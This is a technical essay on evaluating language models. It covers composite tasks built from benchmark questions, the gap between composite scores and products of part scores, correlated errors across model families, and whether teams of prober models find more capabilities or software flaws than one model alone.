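Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) followed most of this procedure in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, building Compositional GSM from GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems. In one example, the first question is how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, if there are 27 unicorns left in the world, a third of them live in the Highlands, and two-thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in a second question about the size of Timothy's locker. Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches and is a quarter of the size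 of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's. Timothy's locker is therefore 48 cubic inches.

The researchers already had code that solved the second questions, so they replaced one number with X and ran the code to get the new correct answer. They chose pairs whose new answer differed from the original, so a model that had memorised the original answer would get no credit. They also kept the new answer fairly close to the old one so that the arithmetic would not become much harder.

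Changing a number can make a question absurd, for example by giving a family 40 children. Hosseini and colleagues collected 16 solutions to each changed question from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. If fewer than four solutions matched the answer key, the researchers checked the question by hand and rewrote it if necessary. About a quarter of the questions needed this manual review, even though the parts came from an established benchmark.

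Errors in the parts also accumulate. If a prober built each composite task from five questions, and each question had a 5% chance of a wrong answer key, as in AutoBencher, then 23% of the composite tasks would have a wrong key, assuming the errors were independent. Questions used in a composite task therefore need to be more reliable than questions used alone.

Shortcuts are harder to detect than wrong answer keys. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that combine everyday knowledge with one arithmetic operation. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical goods. The subject has to know which items are electrical before it can add 1, 3 and 1.

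When Alazraki and colleagues asked GPT-4o for similar questions, it kept including the everyday knowledge that the solver was supposed to supply. One question was about ironing a basket of cotton shirts and a basket of wool sweaters, and it stated that the sweaters shouldn't be ironed. The solver only had to multiply six shirts by three minutes. The researchers stopped using GPT-4o for this and had experts write all 260 questions.

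A prober could catch this mistake by replacing a key word with an invented one. If the sweaters become "blickets", the answer is still 18 minutes, so the question didn't test knowledge of wool. Replacing "leaf blower" the same way makes it impossible to tell whether the object belongs in the cabinet, so that question does depend on knowing what a leaf blower is. For a chain of calculations, the prober can change the first answer and see whether the final answer changes too.

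### Seventy-five million combinations

A short list of skills can produce an enormous number of tests. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test called Skill-Mix, which uses 101 language skills, including literary devices, logic and common sense. The tester picks k skills and a topic at random, and the subject writes a text of at most k − 1 sentences that shows all the skills. A grader model awards one point for each skill shown and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, struggled with three.

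There are N!/(k!(N − k)!) ways to choose k skills from a list of N. With 100 skills, that gives 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and 75,287,520 groups of five. At the ten cents per task that Lu and colleagues paid, testing every group of five once would cost about $7.5 million.

But this number depends only on the length of the list, so it would be the same for a subject that could combine any five skills and for one that could not combine two. The combinations are also far from separate abilities, as an experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows. They trained Llama-2-13B on texts written by GPT-4 that each showed up to three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, yet the model also got better at combining skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense. Its success rate on those combinations rose from 4% to 37% with three skills and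 from 1% to 9% with four.

Most of this improvement seems to come from a general ability to fit several requirements into a short text. A prober that counted each successful combination as a separate discovery would count that one ability thousands of times. Random combinations are still a good defence against memorisation, because any training set could contain only a small fraction of them.

### What the parts predict

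To tell whether a composite task reveals anything new, an evaluator needs to know what score to expect. If a subject answers the first part correctly with probability S₁ and the second with probability S₂, and success on one doesn't affect success on the other, it should get both right with probability S₁ × S₂. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) state this as a general rule for independent questions in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*. Under this rule, a subject with accuracies of 80% and 70% on the parts should score 56% on the composite.

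Hosseini and colleagues subtract this prediction from the subject's actual accuracy on the composite tasks, S_comp:

composition gap = S_comp − S₁ × S₂.

If the subject in this example scores 45%, the gap is −11 percentage points. A negative gap means the subject does worse on the combination than you would expect from its scores on the parts.

In October 2024, most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested had a clear negative gap on Compositional GSM. Across four model families, the cheap models' gaps were 2 to 12 times as large as the expensive models', even though the cheap models' GSM8K scores were similar or only slightly lower. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved over 80% of the problems in a much harder competition benchmark but less than 60% of these pairs of grade-school questions. Some models overlooked details in the first question because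 a second question followed it. Others solved the first question and then made a careless mistake in the second. These models are now two years old, so the results are mainly useful as evidence that the gap can reveal weaknesses that ordinary scores don't show.

Multiplying average success rates gives a reliable prediction only if the prober pairs the parts at random. Suppose half of the parts are easy, with a success rate of 100%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 50%. The average is 75%, so the predicted success rate on pairs is about 56%. If the prober pairs easy parts with easy ones and hard parts with hard ones, the subject will succeed on 100% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard pairs, or 62.5% overall. The subject appears to do better on combinations than its results on the parts predict, but the extra 6 points come entirely from the pairing. Multiplying the success rates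 within each pair and then averaging the products avoids this error.

Repeated attempts cause a larger error in the other direction. Suppose a subject solves each of two parts 20% of the time and has eight attempts at each. It will solve a given part at least once 83% of the time, so multiplying the rates for the two parts predicts 69% for the composite. But the subject solves both parts in the same attempt only 4% of the time, so it will solve the composite at least once in eight attempts only 28% of the time. This 41-point gap appears even though the subject has no difficulty combining the parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that a shortfall of this kind appears whenever there is more than one attempt and the subject sometimes fails each part. An evaluator should therefore compute the prediction from success rates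 on single attempts.

The wording of the prompt can matter as well. Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36% of the time without any context from the first, and 57% of the time when the prompt included an answer to the first. Because the problems were unrelated, the information in that answer can't explain the improvement. The two prompts also gave different instructions, which may explain it. If a composite's instructions differ as much from those for its parts, the gap in scores may be due more to the instructions than to the subject's abilities.

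### How models and people wrote MATH²

The best-documented attempt to have models write composite tasks is MATH², which Shah, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*. They started from MATH, a popular set of high-school competition problems, and a list of 114 skills that a model had extracted from it, such as modular arithmetic and finding areas. Each new question had to combine a skill from algebra or pre-algebra with another chosen at random from elsewhere in MATH. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o served as probers, and each followed five steps:

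1. The model compares the two skills, using three sample problems for each, and rejects the pair if they are too similar.
2. It writes a question that requires both skills, along with a short solution. The prompt includes two sample conversations in which a person criticises a draft and the model improves it.
3. It tries to solve the question without seeing the names of the skills, and looks for reasons why the question might be impossible, such as missing information.
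4. It checks the question and the attempted solution against seven criteria. For instance, there must be a single exact answer, the question must need both skills, and the calculation must not be too long. The model does this four times, and the majority verdict counts.
5. It solves the question four more times and keeps the most common answer. If all four answers are different, the program discards the question.

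In the batches that Shah and colleagues counted, 46% of GPT-4 Turbo's questions survived this process, but only 18% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's did.

Many bad questions still got through. The most common problem was that a question barely used one of its two skills. For example, Claude 3 Opus had to combine geometry with ratios. It wrote a question about a square garden with two crossing paths, each one metre wide, that together cover 36 square metres. The garden's side s satisfies 2s − 1 = 36, so s is 18.5 metres, and finding it doesn't involve ratios.

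The checking step could also fail badly. With an earlier version of the prompt, a model had to check whether a question required rational functions and remainders. The question asked for the probability that the product of four dice rolls is divisible by 36. The model instead confirmed that the question required probability and number theory, and it approved the answer 61/2386. That answer can't be right, because every probability for four dice is a multiple of 1/1,296.

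Graduate students in computer science then reviewed 813 questions and kept 210. They edited 130 of the 210, changing the question in 59 cases and the solution in 97. Both counts include the 26 cases where they changed both. Some edits only corrected grammar or made a solution clearer, but others fixed wrong reasoning or made an impossible question solvable.

The solutions probably needed so much work because MATH² combines skills, not solved questions, so there are no known answers from which to compute the key. The prober has to solve the whole question itself, which a weak prober can't be trusted to do. Compositional GSM computes its keys with code, which makes its questions more mechanical but its answers much more reliable.

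The reviewers also made questions harder. One model had asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a subject can find by calculating the number. A reviewer changed this to the sum of the two smallest prime factors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷, a number too long to work with comfortably. But a + b divides aⁿ + bⁿ when n is odd, so 40 is a factor, and a quick check rules out 3. The two smallest prime factors are therefore 2 and 5, and the answer is 7. GPT-4 Turbo solved 58% of the questions that the reviewers left alone and 30% of those they modified.

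Even so, the models wrote many questions that they could not solve. GPT-4 Turbo answered 48% of its own questions correctly, while o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, answered 76% of them. So at least 28% of the questions were ones that o1-preview solved and GPT-4 Turbo did not. This is one of the few direct results for a prober weaker than its subject. However, each model attempted each question only once, and the prober relied on people to correct its questions and answer keys.

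### The square rule

Shah and colleagues noticed that a model's accuracy on MATH² was usually close to the square of its accuracy on MATH, as the product rule predicts. If the model's average success rate with one skill is X, and the questions pair skills at random, its average success rate with two should be about X².

| Subject | Accuracy on MATH | Predicted accuracy on MATH² | Actual accuracy on MATH² | Difference (points) |
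|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% | +0.2 |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% | +10.5 |

With 210 questions, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 3.4 points, so the result for o1-preview could easily be due to chance. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one, clearly deviates, by about three standard errors. Its positive deviation was the largest among 25 models, and chance would produce one that large in a group of that size only about one time in 20.

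Shah and colleagues suggest that the training of reasoning models helps them generalise. Alternatively, the model's MATH score may be too low. If it had scored 80% instead of 73%, the prediction would match its result on MATH² almost exactly. A closely related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, scored 83% on MATH, so an error of that size is possible.

The nearly perfect match for GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks. Its MATH² score is an average of two quite different results, 65% on the questions that people left unchanged and 50% on those they modified. MATH² also uses some skills more often than MATH does. On a selection of MATH problems with skills in similar proportions to MATH², GPT-4o scored 80.2%, which raises the prediction to 64.3%. Shah and colleagues tested five models on this selection, and each scored between 1 and 7 points lower on MATH² than the square of its new score.

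The reviewers' choice of questions could explain this shortfall. They kept questions they judged difficult enough, partly based on how leading models handled them, and often favoured ones the models had answered incorrectly. Every score would have been lower with stricter selection and higher with looser selection, so a close match with the square can't show that the models combine skills without extra difficulty.

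### Gaps in later studies

More recent studies have found large gaps in some kinds of combination and almost none in others. Alazraki and colleagues report results on the 180 test questions in AgentCoMa for 16 representative models with 3 to 141 billion parameters. On average, a model solved both parts separately for 80% of the questions but solved only 51% of the composites. Llama-3.3-70B, which did best, scored 93.9% and 96.1% on the parts, so the product rule predicts 90% on the composites. It scored 73%, 17 points lower.

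Crowd workers had no such difficulty. They solved both parts for 79% of the questions and the composite for 83%, with different people answering the parts and the composites. The models also had almost no gap on two older benchmarks that combine steps of the same type, one with two arithmetic steps and the other with two factual steps. The difficulty therefore seems to come from mixing everyday knowledge with arithmetic, not from having two steps.

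Longer questions explain only part of the gap. When Alazraki and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy fell much less than it did on the composites. In two of the smaller models, the neurons most important for the composites overlapped substantially with those for the arithmetic part (39% and 54%) but very little with those for everyday knowledge (3% and 10%). The models may have treated the composites as ordinary arithmetic problems. If so, the composites exposed a real weakness in these models that testing the parts separately would not have shown.

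A subject can also fail a composite because its knowledge of one part is unreliable. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to rule this out with questions about the dates of historical events. They counted a composite question only if the subject had answered consistently and correctly about each fact in several wordings, and had answered each sub-question separately. Programs then combined the facts into questions, such as asking the subject to put several events in order.

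Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters knew the facts about equally reliably, scoring 88% to 90%. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 (12%) and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19 (47%). These samples are small. The difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is still unlikely to be luck, but the 12% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is based on only three failures.

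All of the models did much worse on longer chains. With six facts, each failed at least two-thirds of the time. However, the instructions allowed only a few sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, it corrected 70% to 75% of its earlier failures on questions with four or more facts. On questions about the order of several events, where it had failed most often, its failure rate fell to 4%. An evaluator who allowed only short reasoning would have badly underestimated the model's ability to combine facts.

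Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 28% of them to scoring or formatting problems. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) later had the same trouble. The study split 354 difficult mathematics problems into steps. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is considerably stronger than any of the six models tested, wrote the steps from a reference solution. The six models then attempted each step alone. They also attempted the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the list plus the correct answer to each step. They had eight attempts each time, and one correct attempt counted as success.

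Wang and colleagues use "composition gap" for the share of problems in which a subject solved every step separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to all the steps. This share was between 33% and 48%, depending on the subject. It can't be compared with a difference from the product prediction, and it is high partly because the researchers selected problems that a small Qwen model failed as a whole but could solve step by step.

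A substantial part of the apparent gap came from grading errors. The checking program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, and some reference answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the problems in this category, and it flagged 22% to 29% of them in each subject. Without the flagged problems, the share was 24% to 37%.

Even the lower figures may include failures that were not caused by difficulty combining steps. The subjects never attempted the last step alone, because its answer would reveal the answer to the whole problem. A subject may therefore fail because that step is difficult, or because GPT-5.4 left a necessary step out of the list. The researchers had identified 18 cases as genuine failures to combine steps. When they gave these to a different small model, Qwen3-8B, with all the intermediate answers, it solved 16 at least once. Five of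 the 18 had defective reference answers.

One case is much clearer. Qwen3-8B solved both steps of a problem in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it failed the whole problem eight times out of eight. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, solved it six times out of eight. This is good evidence that the problem was solvable and that the smaller model had trouble combining the steps, though we can't tell from one case how common such failures are.

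### What an evaluator can do with the score

A composite score that matches the prediction adds *headroom*, the room to tell good models apart when they all do well on the separate parts. Suppose one subject gets 97% of the parts right and another gets 99%. Detecting a difference that small takes many questions. On chains of ten parts, the expected scores are 74% and 90%, which even a short test will probably separate. But the evaluator could have learned the same thing about the subjects from a large enough test of the parts.

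If the composite score reliably differs from the prediction, the evaluator has discovered something that the parts alone could not have revealed. Before accepting that conclusion, the evaluator should check for more ordinary explanations. Wrong answer keys, strict grading and too little room for reasoning can all push the score below the prediction, while a shortcut or a badly measured part can push it above. A volume control, which spends the same budget on more tests of the separate parts, would help with badly measured parts because it makes the prediction more accurate. The evaluator also needs about 400 composites to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points for a score near 60%, so that a gap of 5 points is two standard errors.

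When the concern is danger, a model's success on a whole chain of tasks can matter even if it could be predicted exactly from its scores on the parts. Suppose that breaking into a protected computer system takes five stages. A model that completes each stage 80% of the time will get through all five in 33% of attempts, while a successor that completes each stage 95% of the time will do so in 77%. The composition gap is zero for both models, but the successor is a much greater threat, and a table of scores for the separate stages would show only a steady improvement.

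The product can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker doesn't have to start again after each mistake. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure in which a system checks the result of each step, keeps it if it passes, and otherwise tries that step again. If each attempt fails the check with probability at most ρ, each accepted result is wrong with probability at most α, and the system allows R attempts at each of N steps, it will complete the whole chain correctly with a probability of at least

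[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

If a chain has five stages, each attempt at a stage fails 20% of the time, and a perfect check allows up to three attempts per stage, the chance of completing the chain is 96%, compared with 33% for a single run. If 2% of the accepted results are wrong, the chance falls to 87%. A realistic test of a dangerous chain should therefore let the subject save its progress wherever an attacker could.

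### Abilities outside the list

Composite tasks cover only the topics of the skills they combine, so someone has to add new skills to the list to cover new topics. The 114 skills behind MATH² all belong to school mathematics, and no combination of them will reveal that a subject can design a protein. Combining more skills from the list can make a task as hard as the prober likes without requiring any knowledge that the prober hadn't thought of.

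But the list may leave out abilities that a subject needs for the combinations. Using everyday knowledge and arithmetic together was not one of the parts in AgentCoMa, and most of the models were poor at it. Handling long chains is also partly separate from knowing the links. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two, four and six facts, its failure rate on questions with eight facts only fell from 81% to 72%. When they included eight-fact questions in the training, the rate fell to 36%. The model's knowledge of the individual facts hardly changed in either case. If a new model completed long chains that its predecessors had failed, the prober would have found an ability that was not on its list.

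Combining two parts can also create a connection that neither part has alone. One of the models that wrote MATH² asked for the smallest positive integer k such that k³ − k is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of k add up to a prime number. Since k³ − k equals (k − 1)k(k + 1), it is divisible by 9 only if one of those factors is a multiple of 9, so k must leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, and the smallest prime with one of those remainders is 17. The smallest number whose digits add up to 17 is 89, which also satisfies the condition about 10. Noticing this link between divisibility and digit sums takes more than applying two skills in turn.

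A correct answer of 89 doesn't prove that the subject noticed the shortcut, because trying every number from 1 to 89 gives the same result. The prober can make the obvious method impractical and see whether the subject still succeeds. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes problems that work this way. One asks how many words of length n can be made from three different letters, with only n − 1 copies of each. For short words, the subject can count each possible mix of letters separately. With n = 20 there are 228 mixes to count, but the subject can take all 3²⁰ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. A program can compute the correct answer, 3,486,784,398, even if the prober only knows the slow method. If the subject reaches that answer in a few lines, it almost certainly used a different method.

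A model that can do the parts won't necessarily find such a method. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on simpler problems. The models improved noticeably on larger versions of the same problems, only a little on problems that combined separately learned skills, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new strategy. A subject that succeeds on the last group may therefore have an ability that the prober did not know to look for. As with the repaired bugs, someone would have to read the subject's working to identify it.

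## Using probers from several model families

If a prober never thought to list a skill, combining the skills it did list won't add the missing one. A prober from another *model family* (the models from one developer, which share training data and methods) might think of it, and evaluators could pool the two probers' tests. But the second prober costs money that could have paid for more tests from the first, and both may overlook many of the same skills.

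### Claude and GPT-4o as probers

Lu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the prober and GPT-4o still as the subject. The two models were of similar strength, and the researchers again counted every task family that passed the novelty filter. From 5,000 proposals, Claude produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, compared with GPT-4o's 1,330 in 25. On a map of the tasks' embeddings, Claude's tasks covered most of the regions GPT-4o's had, along with others such as quantum-inspired biology and reasoning based on synaesthesia.

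The difference is less clear than it looks from the totals. More tasks tend to form more clusters, and Claude's clusters averaged 62 tasks while GPT-4o's averaged 53. The filter compared each proposal only with earlier tasks from the same run, so the totals don't show how many of Claude's tasks GPT-4o had already proposed.

Many of Claude's unusual tasks are also hard to score. In one, GPT-4o had to design a language for the Resonants, an imaginary species that lives in dark water and communicates by echolocation. Its design counted as a success, but it's hard to say what would have counted as a failure. In another, GPT-4o had to create a cipher that assigns each of the 26 letters to one of ten colour words. It used animals instead, which is a clear failure to follow instructions. But even a correct answer would have been a poor cipher, because some letters would have had to share a colour.

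Lu and colleagues suggest using several probers together but did not test this. A fair test would divide 5,000 proposals between Claude and GPT-4o and compare the result with 5,000 from Claude alone. The mixed team could easily do worse, since Claude's run already covered most of GPT-4o's regions.

### What two probers miss together

A team misses a find only if every member misses it. Suppose each of two probers misses 40% of the finds that a much larger effort would make. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they tend to miss the same things, the share that both miss is

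m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is the share that each prober misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.4 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 30.4%. The second prober then raises the team's coverage from 60% to about 70%, instead of to 84%.

A weak prober can be a better partner than a strong one. If the first prober misses 40% of capabilities and the second independently misses 70%, together they miss only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.

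The correlation between two probers doesn't determine how much a third would add. The 30.4% of finds that both miss could arise because no model of this kind can make about 28.6% of the finds, and each model misses 16% of the rest by chance. A third similar prober would then reduce the missed share only to 28.9%, and adding more could never bring it below 28.6%. If the misses followed a different pattern with the same correlation between each pair, a third prober could reduce the missed share to 20.8%.

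A second run of the same prober also misses many of the things the first run missed. The volume control therefore tests whether a prober from another family would share fewer of those misses than a repeat run would.

### Models from different developers make similar mistakes

Most research on similarity between models compares their answers to fixed questions. Such comparisons need a correction for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. A standard measure called *error consistency* is

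(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

so if these two models agree on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend, but all the questions were multiple-choice.

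Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, coming from the same company raised these rates by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second.

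Models from different companies can also be closely related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some reasons why models from different companies may fail alike: their developers train on overlapping public data, adapt or imitate the same underlying models, and use the same test suites.

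Research from 2026 mostly suggests that models from different families make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67, after adjustments for extreme values, among fifteen small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a judge from Google's Gemma family and a Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes did.

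A difference in strength may matter more than a difference in developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how closely errors correlated between models that judged pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. However, adding weaker judges did not always make the majority vote more accurate, because they made more mistakes.

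These shared mistakes are a particular problem when a team of probers has to decide whether a stronger subject is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A team that votes would often reject a lone correct answer that an automatic checker could pick out.

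Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key. Any subject more accurate than that model scored too low. If a new subject disagrees with every prober, evaluators should therefore check the question another way before recording a failure.

A judge from the subject's own family has a different bias, which is to favour models similar to itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges also favoured similar models from other families, so using a judge from another developer does not fully remove the bias.

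### Similar answers are not similar proposals

Two models can give the same wrong answers and still propose very different tests. For example, both might get the date of a battle wrong, but perhaps only one would propose a question about battles. The correlations above describe answers to questions that someone else wrote, so we can't use them as ρ in the formula for what two probers jointly miss.

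Open-ended writing is a somewhat closer comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from three companies. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but the models also made 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

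If probers behave in the same way, pooling them will produce many copies of the most obvious test, and the benefit will come from the rare proposals. Asking a single prober for a list of ideas might be an easier way to get these than adding another model family. Of the 37 comparisons in the new experiment, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

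*Artificial Hivemind* counted two responses as convergent if their embedding similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also passed that threshold, because answers to the same prompt share vocabulary and format. The probers in a team all write tests in response to much the same prompt, so a novelty filter with a fixed similarity threshold could discard many tests that are new.

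### Mixed teams of fuzzers

In software testing, *EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) directly compared a mixed team of fuzzers, which are tools that look for crashes, with multiple copies of one fuzzer. The fuzzers in the mixed team search in different ways. For example, some concentrate on rarely used parts of a program, while others generate inputs by altering sample files. Each team had four processor cores for 24 hours on each of 24 programs, and the researchers averaged the results over ten repeats.

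| Team | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| AFL on all four cores | 34 |
| libFuzzer on all four cores | 36 |
| AFL (two copies), AFLFast, FairFuzz | 37 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, libFuzzer | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer, Radamsa | 60 |

LibFuzzer was the best single fuzzer. The paper gives its total as 37, but its results for the individual programs add up to 36. AFLFast and FairFuzz are modified versions of AFL, and a team of all three did hardly better than AFL alone. Replacing the second copy of AFL with libFuzzer, which tracks its progress through the code differently, raised the number of bugs found by 16.

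Much of the benefit came from not having to know in advance which fuzzer suits which program. Picking the best single fuzzer for each program in hindsight would have found 53 bugs, only 7 fewer than the best team. On one program, libFuzzer alone found two bugs, while the team found one.

The fuzzers also shared their discoveries. Chen and colleagues describe a program that crashes only if one input is "Magic Str" and the other is "Magic Num". One fuzzer is good at guessing the first string and another at guessing the second, so neither can cause the crash alone. When one gets partway, the system copies its input to the other, which can then guess the remaining string. Without this sharing, the team of AFL and its relatives found only 12 bugs instead of 37. Four copies of AFL that did share inputs found far more than 12.

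Language models could share tasks in a similar way through a common archive, with each prober extending what the others wrote. However, the fuzzers work differently by design, whereas language models from competing companies often have similar training. Chen and colleagues also counted only crashes, which are failures rather than capabilities.

### Do different language models find different flaws?

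The closest test with language models also counted failures, but in software rather than in another model. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of a model and an agent program (the software that lets the model read files and run commands) search the same codebase for security flaws, twice each. They merged duplicate reports, had a model from another family review the new findings, and required a working demonstration of each flaw. The 48 runs found 265 distinct flaws. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs.

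This comparison doesn't use equal budgets, since 48 runs should find more flaws than two runs. But GLM-5.3's two runs offer a rough control by showing how much repeating the same model adds. The first run found 127 flaws and the second found 115, of which 82 were the same, so the second run added 33. Together they missed 105 of the 265 flaws, or 40%. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed 29%. The correlation between their misses was 0.41. Another model that finds as many flaws per run would therefore be a better choice for the second run only if its misses were less correlated than that with the first run's.

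The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws GLM-5.3 can find. The second run found 65% of the flaws from the first. If it found the same share of all the flaws the model can find, then the 115 it found imply a total of about 178. The true total is probably higher, because both runs would tend to find the easier flaws. GLM-5.3 might have found many of the other 105 with 46 more runs, but this estimate suggests that the other models found some flaws it would rarely or never have found.

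The case for adding a second model family is stronger when the prober is weak. Gemma-4-31B, a small model from Google, found 19 flaws in its first run and 23 in its second, including all 19 from the first. By the same calculation, its reach was only about 23 flaws, so further runs would have added very little.

A team doesn't need all 24 combinations, however. Only 38 of the 265 flaws were found by just one model, an average of fewer than two per combination. Some of the differences may also come from the agent programs, which differed between some models.

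Other studies differ on how often one model succeeds where the rest fail. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), 14 models tried to repair 56 security flaws, and only two flaws were fixed by just one model. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found more variety in a larger set of ordinary bugs. One small model fixed 26 bugs that no other small model could, while another fixed only five fewer bugs in total but just 10 that no other small model could. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to what it would add to a team. Neither study tested whether the models could find the problems themselves. Finding problems leaves more room for models to differ, because each has to decide where to look.

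Mixing families also helps only partly when models write programs that must not fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared the reliability gained by using a group of programs instead of one with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Mixed groups of three and five programs achieved 43% to 44% of that expected gain, while groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

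*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which programs written separately by people also failed together more often than expected by chance. The causes it discusses include ambiguities and omissions in the specification that all the programmers receive. Evaluators who give every prober the same instructions may likewise create shared blind spots, so it makes sense to vary the instructions and documents as well as the models.

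### When weak members dilute the team

Whether a weak member does harm depends on how the team combines its results. If one model writes a final answer from several proposed answers, a bad proposal can make that answer worse. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) used this method and reported better results when the proposals came from different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that on many benchmarks, repeated proposals from one strong model worked better than a mixture, especially when the other models varied in quality.

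A team of probers only has to pool its findings, so a weak member can't undo what another member has found, but it can still use up the budget. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the weakest model in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, found 13 flaws in its better run. GLM-5.3's second run added 33, so the team would have found at least 20 fewer flaws if that run had gone to Flash-Lite instead.

The comparison changes if the budget is in dollars. A run with GLM-5.3 cost about $105, while a run with Gemma-4-31B cost about 20 cents. At that price, Gemma would be worth adding if it found even one new flaw. For the price of one GLM-5.3 run, a team could also buy about nine runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that found about 105 flaws in each run.

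But these costs leave out the final checks, which can be expensive even when the reports are cheap. After each model had reviewed its own reports, 5.5% to 34.5% of the reported security flaws still proved false or could not be confirmed. In a sample of 24 runs, the models also rejected about a tenth of their valid findings, including ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. A team should therefore apply the same final checks to every member's reports and recheck a sample of the reports that members rejected themselves.

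### Choosing the members

Chen and colleagues suggest judging a fuzzer's contribution by counting the bugs that only it finds. The same measure works for probers if the count includes only valid finds. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly chooses models by the information they add to a group, because accurate models with correlated errors may add little to each other.

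The evaluators first give each candidate prober a short trial. As with the volume control, they pool all the tests, then check and group them using the same procedure. A novelty filter that compares each test with earlier ones is unsuitable because it credits whichever prober went first.

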